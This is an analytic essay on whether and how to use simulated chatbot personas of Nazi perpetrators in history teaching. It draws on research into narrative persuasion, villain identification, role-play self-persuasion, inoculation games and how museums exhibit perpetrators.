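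Stories are not always more persuasive than plain information. One meta-analysis that Green and Appel cite found that statistics changed beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories changed intentions more. They also cite the consumer psychologists Rebecca Krause and Derek Rucker, who found that people examine an argument less closely when it is part of a story. This makes weak arguments more persuasive and can make strong ones less so. Himmler's arguments were weak, so a simulated Himmler has more to gain from anecdotes than the historian correcting him.

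People who accept a story as a whole may still argue against a character in it who promotes something harmful. A film helps them do this with other characters who answer the villain, scenes of what his plans did to people, and an ending. A persona usually comes without any of these, so the student has to supply them herself. She can do that if she has read the documents first, which is another reason to begin with the source packet.

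### Villains who resemble their fans

People generally avoid comparing themselves with bad people, especially those who resemble them. Krause and Rucker (2020), in *Can Bad Be Good?*, suspected that people do this because the comparison threatens their self-image, not because they lack interest. Someone similar to you is interesting because they seem relevant to you, but if they are a murderer, the similarity makes you worry about what you might become. Without that threat, people should be drawn to villains who resemble them. Krause and Rucker thought stories might remove the threat because the villain isn't real.

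The researchers began with data from CharacTour, a website where over 232,000 registered users take personality quizzes and sign up as fans of fictional characters. Villains tended to attract fans who were like them, for example in how organised or crude they were. As Ellwood (2020) explains in *People are attracted to villains who are similar to themselves*, the site also uses quiz answers to match users with characters, and its recommendations might have produced some of this pattern.

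Five experiments with 1,685 participants in total avoid that difficulty. In one, participants expected quizzes that told people which villain they resembled to cause more discomfort than quizzes about heroes, but they expected less discomfort from fictional villains than from real ones. In others, people were more interested in a new show if its main character resembled them, whether hero or villain. Their ratings of how relevant the character was to them helped explain this preference.

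Krause and Rucker then reintroduced the threat by having participants read that people judge others by whom they resemble. These participants lost their extra interest in films with villains like themselves. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Krause (by then Krause-Galoni) describes a version in which people imagined seeing the film on a date. They were *less* interested in a film about a killer if the killer was like them.

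These findings are about which characters people want to watch, which is very different from wanting to kill anyone. The similarities were in ordinary traits such as tidiness and rudeness. A teacher could use the attraction, since a tidy student who is curious about a tidy bureaucrat who helped carry out a genocide may read more about him. But a simulated persona can also exploit it. If a student mentions that she likes dogs and the simulated Hitler replies that he adored his, the software has created a similarity for no educational reason.

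### Does a chat character still feel fictional?

A Himmler persona falls between the real and fictional villains that Krause and Rucker compared, because the man was real but his words are invented. Whether the real man or the invented words matter more to a user probably depends on the setting. The Historical Figures app listed its Nazis in the same catalogue as thousands of celebrities, which made talking to them seem like a game. If a school presents the persona next to a deportation order, students will find it much harder to forget that Himmler was real.

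Privacy could also matter. Usually only one person reads a persona's replies, and she may feel free to explore a similarity to the villain that would embarrass her in front of a date or a class. If Krause and Rucker are right about why the attraction disappears around other people, telling students beforehand that the teacher will read the transcripts should weaken the attraction, but it might also stop them from asking the honest, awkward questions that make an interview useful.

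Together with Green and Brock's results, this leads to the slightly worrying prediction that a disclaimer calling the chat fiction may make users more comfortable with the villain without making them less likely to absorb what he claims. Neither pair of researchers tested a persona, and Green and Brock's story was about a child's murder rather than the murderer's opinions, so the prediction could easily be wrong. A designer could check part of it with a simple survey asking students how uncomfortable they would be to discover that they resembled a fictional villain, Himmler in a biography, or Himmler as a persona.

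If the persona feels real, the discomfort it causes protects people's self-image, but they can also protect it by not engaging. A student who can't bear any likeness to Himmler may decide that Himmler was a monster and stop there, which is what the lesson was meant to prevent.

### What happened when people watched Hitler on film

Films about Hitler provide more direct evidence, since he was real and the actors playing him speak invented lines. The best known is *Downfall* (2004), a German drama about his last days in the Berlin bunker. In *The International Reception of Downfall (Der Untergang, 2004)*, Frey (2022) studied the film's press coverage, mainly in Germany, the United States, Britain and France, and found that sympathy for Hitler was one of three main subjects of debate. Some critics were outraged by scenes in which he is kind to his secretaries or compliments the cook on her vegetarian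 ravioli. One journalist defending the film replied that these scenes came straight from the historical record.

Bernd Eichinger, who produced *Downfall*, said the film's value lay in making no value judgements. The German critic Tobias Kniebe answered that every camera angle and every close-up is a judgement. The same applies to personas. A student who heard a simulated Hitler talk only about his secretaries would have a false picture of him, even if every statement were true.

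Reviews record what critics feared or admired, but audiences may have felt something else. The best numbers on audience reactions are for a comedy, Dani Levy's *Mein Führer*. In the film, set at the turn of 1945, Hitler is too depressed to give his New Year speech. Goebbels brings in Adolf Grünbaum, a Jewish acting coach, and the lessons turn into therapy for Hitler's miserable childhood. DW's *Hitler Comedy Breaks Taboos* describes the character as a whimpering, bed-wetting drug addict who plays with a toy battleship in the bath.

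Levy is Jewish, and his mother escaped from Germany to Switzerland as a girl. He wanted to give Germans new images of Hitler, whom he considered pathetic and ridiculous. Stephan Kramer of the Central Council of Jews in Germany agreed that laughing about Hitler was "neither taboo nor forbidden", according to DW's *The Last Laugh*, but he sharply criticised Levy's film and compared it unfavourably with those of Charlie Chaplin and Mel Brooks.

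In 2007 the psychologist Anna Baumert and her colleagues surveyed 110 cinemagoers at a comedy about Hitler, one group before the film and another after it. Both groups had chosen to see the film, so the comparison isn't skewed by differences between people who would buy a ticket for a Hitler comedy and people who wouldn't. They rated how they felt about Hitler on a *feeling thermometer*, a scale that here ran from 0 (negative) to 10 (positive). The average rating was 0.46 in the group surveyed before the film and 1.01 in the group surveyed after it.

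Herzner (2016), in *Die Wahrnehmung der Figur Adolf Hitler in Daniel Levys „Mein Führer“*, reports these figures, though he puts the audience at about 150. He adds that the softening was strongest among viewers who favoured right-wing parties. Viewers did not feel significantly more pity for Hitler, and they rejected the film's suggestion that his childhood explained his hatred. Baumert and her colleagues had written that watching Hitler do kind and sociable things makes viewers feel less negative and see him more as a human being. This audience did feel less negative about him, but did not see him as noticeably more human.

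In 2015 and 2016, Herzner repeated the exercise with 50 students in a film course at the University of Regensburg. They came from 18 countries, including Poland, Japan, Brazil and the United States. Again, half answered before the film and half after. Hitler's average score was 0.56 among those who had not yet seen the film and 2.7 among those who had. Herzner calls the group that had seen the film the control group, which reverses the normal usage, and a reader who misses this will think the film made people colder toward Hitler.

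On a scale from 0 to 5, agreement that Hitler was only a "small figure" in the Nazi power structure was 1.125 before the film and 2.16 after. Herzner thinks this is because the film's Goebbels is so dominant that Hitler looks like his puppet. Agreement that Hitler was basically a human being like any other was almost the same, at 2.5 before and 2.48 after. The students also rated Eva Braun, Goebbels and Himmler more warmly after the film. Herzner suspects ignorance, since many had never heard of Himmler. Ignorance may explain the result for Himmler, but it is unlikely to explain the one for Hitler.

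Herzner's figures deserve a good deal of caution. Each group had only about 25 people, and he doesn't report how much their answers varied. The groups may also have differed from the start, since those who answered before the film thought they knew slightly more about Nazism. And an average rise of 2.14 could mean that everyone warmed by about two points or that six people warmed by nine, so anyone who tests a persona should report the individual scores as well as the average.

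The questionnaire was about Adolf Hitler, but students who had just spent an hour and a half laughing at an actor in a bath may have partly rated the actor. A persona will cause the same confusion. A student who says she feels fairly positive about Himmler might mean that the software was fun to use.

### Harm, or the loss of a caricature?

A score of 1.01 out of 10 is still intense dislike, and 2.7 is close to it. Scores this near zero have much more room to rise than to fall. Herzner describes the second rise as almost fivefold, which is correct but misleading, because a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 would also be fivefold and nobody would notice it in conversation.

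Levy defends the rise as a benefit. He said his film took the demon out of Hitler, and that blaming everything on a demon makes people forget the other perpetrators and the millions who went along. On this view, someone who gives Hitler a zero may be reacting to a caricature, and a slightly higher score could mean she has started to think of him as a person. Teachers who want students to recognise the early stages of an atrocity have some reason to sympathise with this view.

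The data don't support very well the idea that viewers came to see Hitler as a man instead of a demon. If they had, more of them should have agreed that he was a human being like any other, but agreement didn't rise in either study. The shift among Herzner's students towards seeing him as a small figure is also in the wrong direction. Levy wanted responsibility to extend to others as well as Hitler, but these students seem to have moved some of it from Hitler to Goebbels. That excuses Hitler, and it would be a failure even if their feelings towards him had stayed at zero.

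So a small rise in warmth is hard to interpret on its own. If students can explain more about how the crimes happened and still hold Hitler fully responsible, that is reassuring. If they can explain no more than before and blame him less, the simulation has done harm, even if their thermometer ratings of him stay low. Herzner recommends more preparation and discussion, including comparing the film's characters with biographical texts about the real people.

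It also matters whose feelings change. An average rise of a tenth of a point is trivial if it is spread over a whole class, but it could also come from one boy who already admired Hitler and now admires him much more. Baumert's result for right-wing sympathisers suggests this can happen. *Shame on Me?* (Kopf-Beck, Gaisbauer and Dengler, 2017) describes similar evidence from a 1981 study by Hormuth and Stephan of the American television series *Holocaust*. Viewers who identified with the Nazis were the most likely to blame the Jews for their own persecution, more so than people who identified with the Nazis but had not watched. The series may have hardened their views, but people chose whether to watch, so the two groups may have differed already.

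Kopf-Beck and colleagues showed 224 German pupils excerpts from films and documentaries about the Holocaust. They treated closeness to the perpetrators as one possible defence against feeling ashamed of one's country, along with distancing oneself from the victims, blaming them, and calling the Holocaust irrelevant. The films could encourage shame as well as hinder it. A German pupil who takes Himmler's side in a chat may therefore be protecting his picture of his own country, and making the persona less likeable would do little to change that.

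### Does explaining evil excuse it?

Even a persona that nobody likes could make people more lenient by helping to explain the crimes. Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz, thought one must not understand what happened there because "to understand is almost to justify". Christopher Browning, a historian who studied a German police battalion that shot Jews in Poland, answers that explaining is not excusing. Pleasants (2021), in *Excuse and justification*, thinks both positions are too simple. There is also some experimental evidence on whether explaining crimes makes people more lenient.

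*Accounting for Evil and Cruelty* (Miller, Gordon and Buddie, 1999) reports three exploratory studies. People who first had to explain why someone had done something harmful judged that person more leniently than people who judged without explaining first. Other participants read a psychologist's explanation. According to Pleasants, if it stressed the situation rather than the wrongdoer's character, they thought the psychologist was letting the wrongdoer off, but they did not become more lenient themselves. Producing an explanation seems to make people more lenient, while reading one may have little effect.

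*Account-giving for a corporate transgression influences moral judgment* found something similar with a company that used child labour. Among 324 students, those who had to devise a justification, an excuse or an apology for the practice condemned it less than those who had to devise a denial or only read about it.

This is partly good news for personas, because a student in the interview format mostly hears Himmler's explanations, while one in an embodied role has to invent them. But written work can also require students to explain in their own words, as does the question recommended earlier, how Himmler could describe mass murder as decent. It is still a good question, since a lesson that never asks students to explain anything isn't worth much, but the teacher should follow it with another about responsibility. Asking for a moral judgement before the explanation might also help, though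 Miller and colleagues did not show that it would, because the people who judged first had not yet explained anything.

Pleasants doubts that the effects of spending a few minutes on a psychologist's theory tell us much about the effects of longer study. In the course on the Holocaust and genocide that he has taught for many years, about half the students prefer explanations based on social pressure, and those students tend to be more forgiving. His impression is that some of them accepted the explanation first and became more lenient afterward. An hour of conversation with a persona is probably closer to his course than to Miller's experiments, because the student keeps asking questions and fitting the answers together.

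A more lenient judgement isn't necessarily a mistake. *Explaining the Inexplicable* surveyed people in Germany, Israel and Poland about the causes of the Holocaust. Israeli Jews who put more weight on circumstances, and less on Germans being evil by nature, had warmer feelings about Germany today. The survey can't establish whether the explanation or the warmth came first, but few people would call those feelings a harm, since they concern living Germans who did not commit the crimes.

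Pleasants separates three ideas that people confuse in this argument. An action is *justified* if it was not wrong after all, as when an apparent murder turns out to be self-defence. It is *excused*, fully or partly, if it was wrong but the person deserves less blame for it. Only the victims can *forgive* it, and those who were murdered no longer can. No account of Himmler's motives could justify genocide, so the dispute is about whether his motives excuse him, even partly.

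A person may be excused on two main grounds. Either they could not easily have acted otherwise, perhaps because of a threat, or they did not know the act was wrong and could not reasonably have been expected to. An explanation may supply facts that bear on either ground, but somebody still has to decide whether those facts are enough. Browning's policemen could decline to shoot without official punishment, yet they faced strong pressure from their comrades. Browning refuses to excuse them, but admits that he might have been a killer in their place. Pleasants thinks a reasonable person could take that admission as a reason to blame the policemen somewhat less.

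*Explanation and Condemnation* likewise concludes that some good ways of understanding people can make us less inclined to condemn them. For instance, someone who attends closely to how vulnerable people are to bad circumstances may become more merciful. A designer therefore can't promise that a persona will explain perpetrators without affecting how harshly students judge them. But the lesson can require students to state their reasons for excusing a perpetrator and check them against the evidence.

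Himmler easily fails the first test, since he was giving the orders. The second takes more thought, because a student could argue that he sincerely believed the killing was right, and a faithful persona would insist on it. But at Posen he told his generals that the killing was a glorious page of their history that would never be written. The student can ask the persona why it had to stay secret if he was so sure it was glorious.

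## Choosing whether the user questions the villain or plays him

In the interview format, a student questions the villain, for example by asking a simulated Himmler why a deed he called glorious had to stay secret. If she plays Himmler herself, she has to come up with his answer. Two other roles lie between these. She can debate the simulated perpetrator, either as herself or as somebody of the time. Or she can play a bystander or official caught up in the events, such as a policeman or a member of parliament, and decide how to respond to what the perpetrators want.

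The roles differ mainly in whose reasons the student has to put into words. An interviewer only needs to ask questions. A debater has to give reasons against the perpetrator, an official has to justify whatever he chooses to do, and a student playing Himmler has to give Himmler's reasons. This matters because people tend to move towards views they have argued for, even when someone else assigned them the side.

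### How arguing for a view changes the speaker

In 1954, the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King tested whether giving a talk persuades the speaker more than the listeners. Male students took turns giving talks from prepared outlines, with forecasts on dull subjects such as the future of cinemas and the supply of meat. On two of the three topics, the speakers moved further towards the talk's conclusion than the listeners did. Two years later, King and Janis found that students who improvised a speech changed their minds more than students who read one aloud. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) summarises the two studies as showing that people who have to improvise a speech for a view they reject move privately towards that view.

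This may be because a speaker looks for arguments on only one side, chooses those she finds convincing, and remembers them better afterwards. People may also trust an argument more if they thought of it themselves. These effects would make improvising riskier than reading a script, and a student who plays the villain usually improvises, since she types her own lines.

Festinger and Carlsmith's own experiment shows one way the effect can fail. Students spent an hour on deliberately boring tasks, and the researchers then paid some of them to tell the next person that the tasks were enjoyable. Those paid $1 later rated the tasks 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5. Those paid $20 rated them −0.05, close to the −0.45 from students who hadn't lied. The researchers attributed the difference to *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of having said something one doesn't believe. In their view, the $20 gave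 students a good enough reason for lying that they didn't need to change their minds.

Assigning a student the villain's role may not protect her from moving toward his views. Dissonance theory implies that assigned roles are fairly safe, because the teacher's instruction gives the student an obvious excuse. But in 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues published a replication of a related experiment, run in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. People who wrote an essay against their own view ended up closer to the essay's position than people who wrote a neutral one. Stressing that they were free to refuse made no detectable difference.

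It is less clear what happens when the speaker cares deeply about the issue, and the main theories make competing predictions, according to Sarup (1981), in *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change*. Few students have firm opinions about meat supplies, but most already think that genocide is wrong. The nearest evidence is probably the child-labour study, in which students who had to justify, excuse or apologise for the practice condemned it less. Playing Himmler would probably make an ordinary student a little more lenient towards some of his reasons, without converting her. A smaller shift would be enough to convert a student who already half agreed with him.

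### Experiments with villain roles

In 2014 Gunwoo Yoon and Patrick Vargas reported that playing a villain for five minutes made people nastier to strangers. They had 194 undergraduates fight enemies in a game as Superman, Voldemort (the villain of the Harry Potter books) or a plain circle. Then, in a supposedly unrelated taste test, each student poured chocolate or chilli sauce for a future participant, who would have to eat all of it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Virtual Avatars May Impact Real-World Behavior*, the Voldemort players poured nearly twice as much chilli sauce as chocolate, and the Superman players did roughly the reverse. In a second experiment, with 125 students, playing the character had a stronger effect than watching someone else play.

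This would be a powerful argument against embodied roles, but the data may be unsound. Hilgard (2019), in *Comment on Yoon and Vargas (2014)*, argues that the effect is improbably large and that the amounts poured varied far too little within some of the groups. He presents his own data to show how unlikely such uniform pouring is, and suspects an error in the data collection or analysis that could invalidate the results. It would be unwise to base a lesson on the chilli sauce result.

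An *avatar* is the figure that represents a user in a virtual setting. Jorge Peña, Jeffrey Hancock and Nicholas Merola (2009) found that people whose avatars wore black cloaks were more aggressive than people whose avatars wore white ones. The review *Learning Empathy Through Virtual Reality* describes another of their experiments, in which avatars dressed as members of the Ku Klux Klan led people to write more aggressive stories, with themes such as murder and vengeance, than avatars dressed as doctors did. But writing a violent story is not the same as acting violently, and someone who has just worn a Klan robe on screen may simply think the researchers want a violent story.

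A third experiment used a more natural measure. In *Superman vs. BAD Man*, Happ, Melzer and Steffgen (2013) had students play a bloody fighting game as either Superman or the Joker, Batman's enemy, and then gave them a chance to return a lost letter. UBC Video Game Law's *Games, Violence, and Your Brain* reports that 60 students played for 15 minutes. The fighting was the same for everyone, but the Superman players were more likely to return the letter. The experiment seems to have had no group with a neutral character, so the Joker may have made people less helpful, or Superman may have made them more helpful.

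The researchers also encouraged some players to empathise with their character, which amplified the difference between hero and villain, the British Psychological Society reports. Happ, Melzer and Steffgen (2014), in *Like the Good or Bad Guy*, followed this up with two experiments of 80 people each, using a text or a video clip to induce empathy before play. They concluded that empathy can help or harm depending on the game and the character. This is a useful warning for teachers, who often treat empathy as good in itself. A designer who introduces a playable perpetrator by describing his unhappy childhood encourages the kind of empathy that may do harm.

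Yoon and Vargas, by contrast, found that it didn't matter how much players identified with their avatar. Given Hilgard's criticisms, Happ's result is the better guide, but it comes from small samples.

Playing a villain can also make people feel guilty. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues (2014) had some of their 185 participants play a shooting game as a terrorist and others play it as a United Nations soldier. Those who played the terrorist felt guiltier, and players who felt more guilt put more weight on avoiding harm and treating people fairly on a morality questionnaire. The title, *Being Bad in a Video Game Can Make Us Morally Sensitive*, is a little strong for this finding, because people who care more about harm may have felt guiltier in the first place. Grizzard and colleagues reported in 2017 that the guilt faded when people played the villain repeatedly over several days. Discomfort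 therefore probably won't keep a user at a distance from a villain she plays every evening.

These studies are all small, but there are many more on avatars in general. People tend to behave the way they would expect someone who looks like their avatar to behave, which is known as the *Proteus effect*. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect* (Martin Coesel, Biancardi and Buisine, 2024) cites two meta-analyses that put its average size at a correlation of about 0.24. At that size, nearly seven in ten people with a tall avatar, for example, would act more confidently than the average person with a short one. The larger meta-analysis, of 56 experiments, found stronger effects in virtual reality than on flat screens.

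Avatars seem to influence people, though modestly. Most of these experiments varied height, attractiveness, clothing or similar features, and few involved a villain. Some found no effect, especially when they varied the avatar's gender. Researchers also disagree about the cause. People may infer their own attitudes from how they look, or a costume may just bring certain ideas to mind. Martin Coesel and colleagues doubt the first explanation, the most popular one, and think that taking the character's perspective deserves more attention. If they are right, a text chat with no visible body could still influence the user, but it should have less influence if the effect comes from the costume.

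### Games that teach by making the player a manipulator

Some psychologists put people in a villain's role to protect them from manipulation. Their method, *inoculation*, exposes someone to a weakened form of a manipulative message, along with a warning or rebuttal, so that she resists the real thing later. The best-known game of this kind is *Bad News*, in which the player takes the role of a fake news creator. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* explains that the game combines warnings about fake news with small doses of six techniques used to produce it.

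*Radicalise* comes closest of these games to giving the player a perpetrator's role. Saleh, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021) developed and tested it in *Active inoculation boosts attitudinal resistance against extremist persuasion techniques*. The player is Chief Recruitment Officer of the Anti-Ice Freedom Front, an invented group that wants to blow up the polar ice caps with nuclear weapons. Over about 15 minutes, she picks out a vulnerable person on social media, gains his trust, isolates him from friends and family, and presses him to act for the group. She chooses each message from a few options. Two meters show her score and how credible her target finds her, and she loses if her credibility reaches zero. She earns a badge after each of the four stages.

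The researchers had the user play the villain partly out of tact. Someone at risk of recruitment may resent being told she is at risk, but by playing the recruiter she can see how recruitment works without anyone calling her vulnerable.

Researchers assigned 135 British adults to play a recruiter in *Radicalise* and 156 to play Tetris. Before and after playing, everyone rated how manipulative the sender was in six invented WhatsApp conversations, on a scale from 1 to 7. Afterwards, the recruiters' average rating was 6.22 and the Tetris players' was 5.64. This difference of 0.71 standard deviations means the average recruiter scored higher than about three-quarters of the Tetris group. Recruiters also became better at recognising which people in a set of short profiles would be vulnerable to extremists. Their ratings of two people who weren't especially vulnerable barely differed from the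 Tetris group's, so they had not started to see vulnerability in everyone.

These results are impressive for a quarter of an hour of play, but they are narrow. Players answered the second round of questions right after the game, with no later follow-up. Saleh and colleagues say they can't tell whether players' beliefs changed or whether the players would resist a real recruiter. They couldn't select people at risk of recruitment. They also didn't ask whether players had become more willing to manipulate anyone, which a teacher would want to know before assigning the role of Göring. Because the comparison group played Tetris, the trial can't show that playing the villain was what helped. Four short lessons on recruitment techniques might have worked just as well.

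*Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* (Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports later trials that tested the player's role directly, using two versions of a game called *Bad Vaxx*. Both teach four manipulation techniques, each represented by a character such as the fake expert Dr. Forge. In one version the player fights these characters, and in the other she becomes their apprentice and helps them spread falsehoods about vaccines. The researchers thought the apprentice's role might work better, because players' unease about their own behaviour could motivate them to guard against manipulation.

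Across three trials of the game *Bad Vaxx* with 2,326 Americans, fighting the manipulators worked at least as well as joining them. The table gives the pooled improvement over people who didn't play, in standard deviations.

| What players got better at | Fighting the manipulators | Joining them |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing that misleading posts are manipulative | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Telling misleading posts from honest ones | 0.31 | 0.16 |
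| Preferring to share honest posts | 0.34 | 0.11 |

The differences between the versions were not always statistically significant, and both groups learned to name the techniques equally well. But in the largest trial, the apprentices rated honest posts as more manipulative than the other players did, so the villain's role may have made them a bit too suspicious. Appel and colleagues adapted the villainous version from the heroic one, which could have made it less clear. Still, two of them, Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, had helped create both *Bad News* and *Radicalise*, so they had little reason to want this result.

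Inoculation can also work without a game. In *Vaccinating Against Hate*, 357 people read left-wing or right-wing extremist propaganda, some of them after a written warning about it. Those who were warned argued against the propaganda more and found the extremist group less credible, and both reactions were associated with less willingness to support the group. The effect of a game may last longer, however. Appel and colleagues mention an earlier comparison in which a game and a set of infographics worked about equally well at first, but only the game had a detectable effect a week later, which is still a short time for judging a history lesson.

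### Why the two groups of studies disagree

The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because the avatar experiments measured how people treated strangers or what they wrote, while the inoculation trials tested whether people could recognise manipulation. A player could become better at spotting a recruiter's tricks and slightly more comfortable using them, and neither group of studies would have detected both changes.

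The games also differ in what they draw attention to. In *Radicalise*, the score rises as the recruitment goes well, but the game also divides the recruitment into named stages, so the player sees isolation as a technique and not just as a good move. A fighting game with the Joker explains nothing about him. A student playing a Nazi may win votes with a threat or a false promise. If nobody names it, she has practised the method without necessarily learning to recognise it.

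The Anti-Ice Freedom Front has no arguments that anyone could come to believe, and the player selects its messages instead of writing them. Both features should limit self-persuasion. But a student who improvises a speech about national humiliation and the need for order has to put the case in his own words, using arguments that persuaded millions of people, some of which can still sound reasonable.

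Players in the inoculation trials also left the role. Minutes after recruiting someone in the game, they read messages from a stranger and judged whether he was manipulative. This step is worth copying, though it was part of the test rather than the game. The Voldemort and Joker players went straight from playing the villain to making a decision about another person.

Learning to recognize manipulation techniques is a limited goal. *Technique-Based Inoculation Against Real-World Misinformation* (2022) tested players of the game *Bad News* on real examples. Their resistance improved by 0.37 standard deviations when an example used a technique from the game and by only 0.10 when it didn't. A student who can spot a Nazi's rhetorical tricks may still be unable to say what is false in a calm antisemitic claim that uses none of them.

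### One lesson in four roles

Suppose a class of seventeen-year-olds has studied how Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. The teacher wants them to explain why so many politicians who weren't Nazis voted that March for the Enabling Act, which let his government make laws without parliament. The act needed a two-thirds majority, and the Catholic Centre Party supplied crucial votes. Only the Social Democrats voted against it. The government had kept the Communist deputies out, and stormtroopers stood in and around the hall.

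The perpetrator is Hermann Göring, who presided over the session and controlled the police in Prussia, the largest German state. A month earlier, he had enrolled stormtroopers as auxiliary policemen. Göring is a better choice than Himmler because he stood trial at Nuremberg, so a designer can base the persona's excuses on ones he really made.

A student who interviews Göring might ask whether the Nazis took power legally. He will say yes, with some justification, and she has to find the questions that expose what he leaves out, such as where the Communist deputies were and who the new policemen were. This teaches her to test a half-truth against documents. But she may ask polite, general questions and get a series of confident speeches in reply. Göring could also be jovial, and a class that enjoys his company may stop pressing him. The teacher can require each student to bring two documents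 and use both.

*The opponent in debate* speaks as a Social Democrat and argues against the bill. Self-persuasion helps here, because the student works out her own reasons for defending a parliament. But a debate can make dictatorship look like one of two respectable options, and a persona built on a current language model may well argue better than she does. It would also be false to suggest that the better speech could have won, because stormtroopers were in the building. The motion should be a claim that evidence can settle, such as "parliament passed this act freely", and never whether Jews or Communists were a danger to Germany.

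*The official* is a Centre Party deputy who has to vote that evening. Hitler has promised to respect the churches. Refusing may bring violence, and some colleagues think a yes vote will preserve a little influence. This role answers the teacher's question most directly, because the majority depended on people like him. But students know how the story ends, a weakness Holocaust educators point out in all such exercises, and most will vote no and feel pleased with themselves. A better task is to assign everyone the yes vote, have them write the deputy's private reasons, and then have another student challenge those reasons using only what people knew in March 1933. Since writing the reasons may make the class more forgiving, each student should also state what the deputy was responsible for.

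A student who plays *the perpetrator*, Göring, has to win over the Centre Party. She would learn how promises and threats work together, and why the Nazis wanted a vote when they had so many armed men. But she would also be improvising a case for dictatorship in front of friends, with a clear way to win. If the software plays the wavering deputy, he may give in too easily, which would reward bad arguments and make the real deputies look like fools. Some classmates may have to watch her act out contempt for people like them.

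A student can get much of the same lesson by advising the villain's target. In *Promoting Online Safety by Simulating Unsafe Conversations with LLMs*, Hoffman, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which one language model plays a scammer, another plays his target, and the user advises the target. They have not yet measured whether anyone learns from it, but it would suit this lesson well. The student watches as Göring tries to manipulate a simulated deputy, identifies his techniques and suggests a reply. She sees every technique, and the *Bad Vaxx* results suggest that she would lose little by not using them herself.

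For most classes, the official or the adviser is the best choice for this question, but the interviewer is best if the aim is to practise handling evidence.

### When an embodied role is defensible

It is harder to justify letting a student play the perpetrator, but not impossible. A drama course may need it, or a class may still not understand how the persuasion worked after advising its target. The evidence supports doing it only under fairly strict conditions:

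- The teacher can say what this role adds to the others. "It will be more engaging" isn't enough, since players of *Bad Vaxx* enjoyed both versions about equally.
- The student chooses among moves that the perpetrator really made, and doesn't compose new arguments for his ideology. If she must speak his words, she reads them from a source.
- The software or the teacher names each technique as she uses it. No score rises with the number of people she deceives or harms.
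- The role lasts minutes, not weeks, and somebody else ends it. She then changes sides by analysing an unfamiliar speech as a listener and writing an answer to it, before the class debriefing.
- As with any simulation, students know the history beforehand and can opt out, which here includes not having to watch.
- The teacher checks attitudes as well as skills, ideally again after a few weeks. If students can name more techniques but blame Göring less, the next class should play the adviser.

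## What museums do to show perpetrators without honouring them

Museums were presenting murderers to the public long before chatbots could simulate them. Curators can't control what visitors feel about Hitler, but they decide how large his portrait is, what hangs next to it and what people walk past before they reach it. Their work is especially awkward at places where perpetrators lived or planned their crimes, because little on the site points to the victims. One is Obersalzberg, in the Bavarian Alps, where Hitler had a home. In its annual report for 2011, the Obersalzberg Documentation Center described its task as recalling the deeds without giving the perpetrators a monument. The center had 156,730 visitors that year, and the mountain still attracts admirers of Hitler as well as tourists.

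### Making Hitler smaller

In October 2010, the German Historical Museum in Berlin opened an exhibition about how Hitler won and kept the support of ordinary Germans. *Hitler and the Germans. Nation and Crime*, the exhibition's web page, explains that his personal qualities can't account for his power and that the fears and hopes of German society mattered more.

The curators chose objects accordingly. Visitors saw beer mats, playing cards and swastika lampshades. They also saw a tapestry, described in Bend Bulletin's *Exhibit showcases exaltation of Hitler* (2010), that a church congregation had woven to celebrate the union of church, state and party. The exhibition included almost nothing that Hitler had touched. Simone Erpel, one of the three curators, said they turned down a collector's offer of Hitler's briefcase because such relics might encourage a cult, according to Dawn's *Exhibition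 on Hitler opens in Berlin*. DW's *Hitler and the Germans* (2010) reports that they also refused his uniforms, and that the posters carried text and no picture of him. Hans-Ulrich Thamer, another curator, ruled out recordings of Hitler's speeches and a 1939 portrait of him as a visionary hero. "We must not create any opportunity for people to identify with him," he told reporters, according to the NZ Herald.

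Where Hitler did appear, he was often small. Fox News mentions bronze busts on austere pedestals and a tiny toy Hitler behind a lectern. Visitors look down at a toy instead of up, as they would at a monumental portrait. Lighting matters for a similar reason, because a spotlight on one face in a dark room presents that person like the star of a play.

*Der Spiegel*, the German news magazine, thought the organisers were "afraid of their own courage" in leaving out the monumental portraits, as Artdaily's *Exhibition at Berlin's German Historical Museum Views Hitler's Hold on Germans* (2010) reports. The magazine had a point, because if an exhibition is meant to explain why millions of people adored Hitler, and the curators remove everything that made him look impressive, those millions may seem merely stupid. Visitors who see them that way learn little about how they might be taken in themselves.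 However, Stephan Kramer of the Central Council of Jews in Germany, who had strongly criticised Levy's comedy, told JTA that he saw no danger of glorification in the exhibition.

Nobody seems to have compared visitors who saw a uniform or heard a speech with visitors who didn't. The curators' worry about relics is reasonable, but it and Spiegel's complaint are both professional judgements.

### Putting the crimes beside the idyll

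Museums can't rely only on leaving things out, because an exhibition about propaganda has to show some. In the German Historical Museum's flyer *Hitler und die Deutschen* (2010), the Berlin curators promised to use counter-images, other pictures that would "break" the message of each propaganda product.

The whole exhibition at Obersalzberg relies on contrasting Nazi propaganda with evidence of Nazi crimes. Nazi photographers used the mountain scenery to present Hitler as a kindly neighbour, and millions of copies of their pictures circulated across the country. The current exhibition, which opened in 2023, focuses on the places where the crimes happened and the fate of the victims, according to the Obersalzberg Documentation Center's *Idyll & Atrocity*. Each main chapter of the catalogue opens by pairing an idyllic photograph from the mountain with one showing Nazi crimes or their effects,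 according to a review by Späth (2025). The book ends with the voices of seven Holocaust survivors.

The catalogue also connects decisions with their consequences. It describes Hitler's 1941 decision at Obersalzberg on a decree that called on German soldiers to treat Soviet civilians with brutal force, and shows what the war then looked like in the Soviet Union. This may be the most useful pairing for anyone simulating a perpetrator, because orders are often dull and euphemistic, and it is harder for their author to explain them away next to a record of what happened in a particular village.

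The Topography of Terror, on the site of the Gestapo and SS headquarters in Berlin, is plainer still. Domus (2010) describes its building as a grey metal box with little symbolism, and asks what architecture could suit perpetrators when the language of memorials belongs to victims. Inside, panels combine photographs with short texts and quotations, and consoles underneath hold documents on the same theme (Topography of Terror), so visitors can check the panels against the documents.

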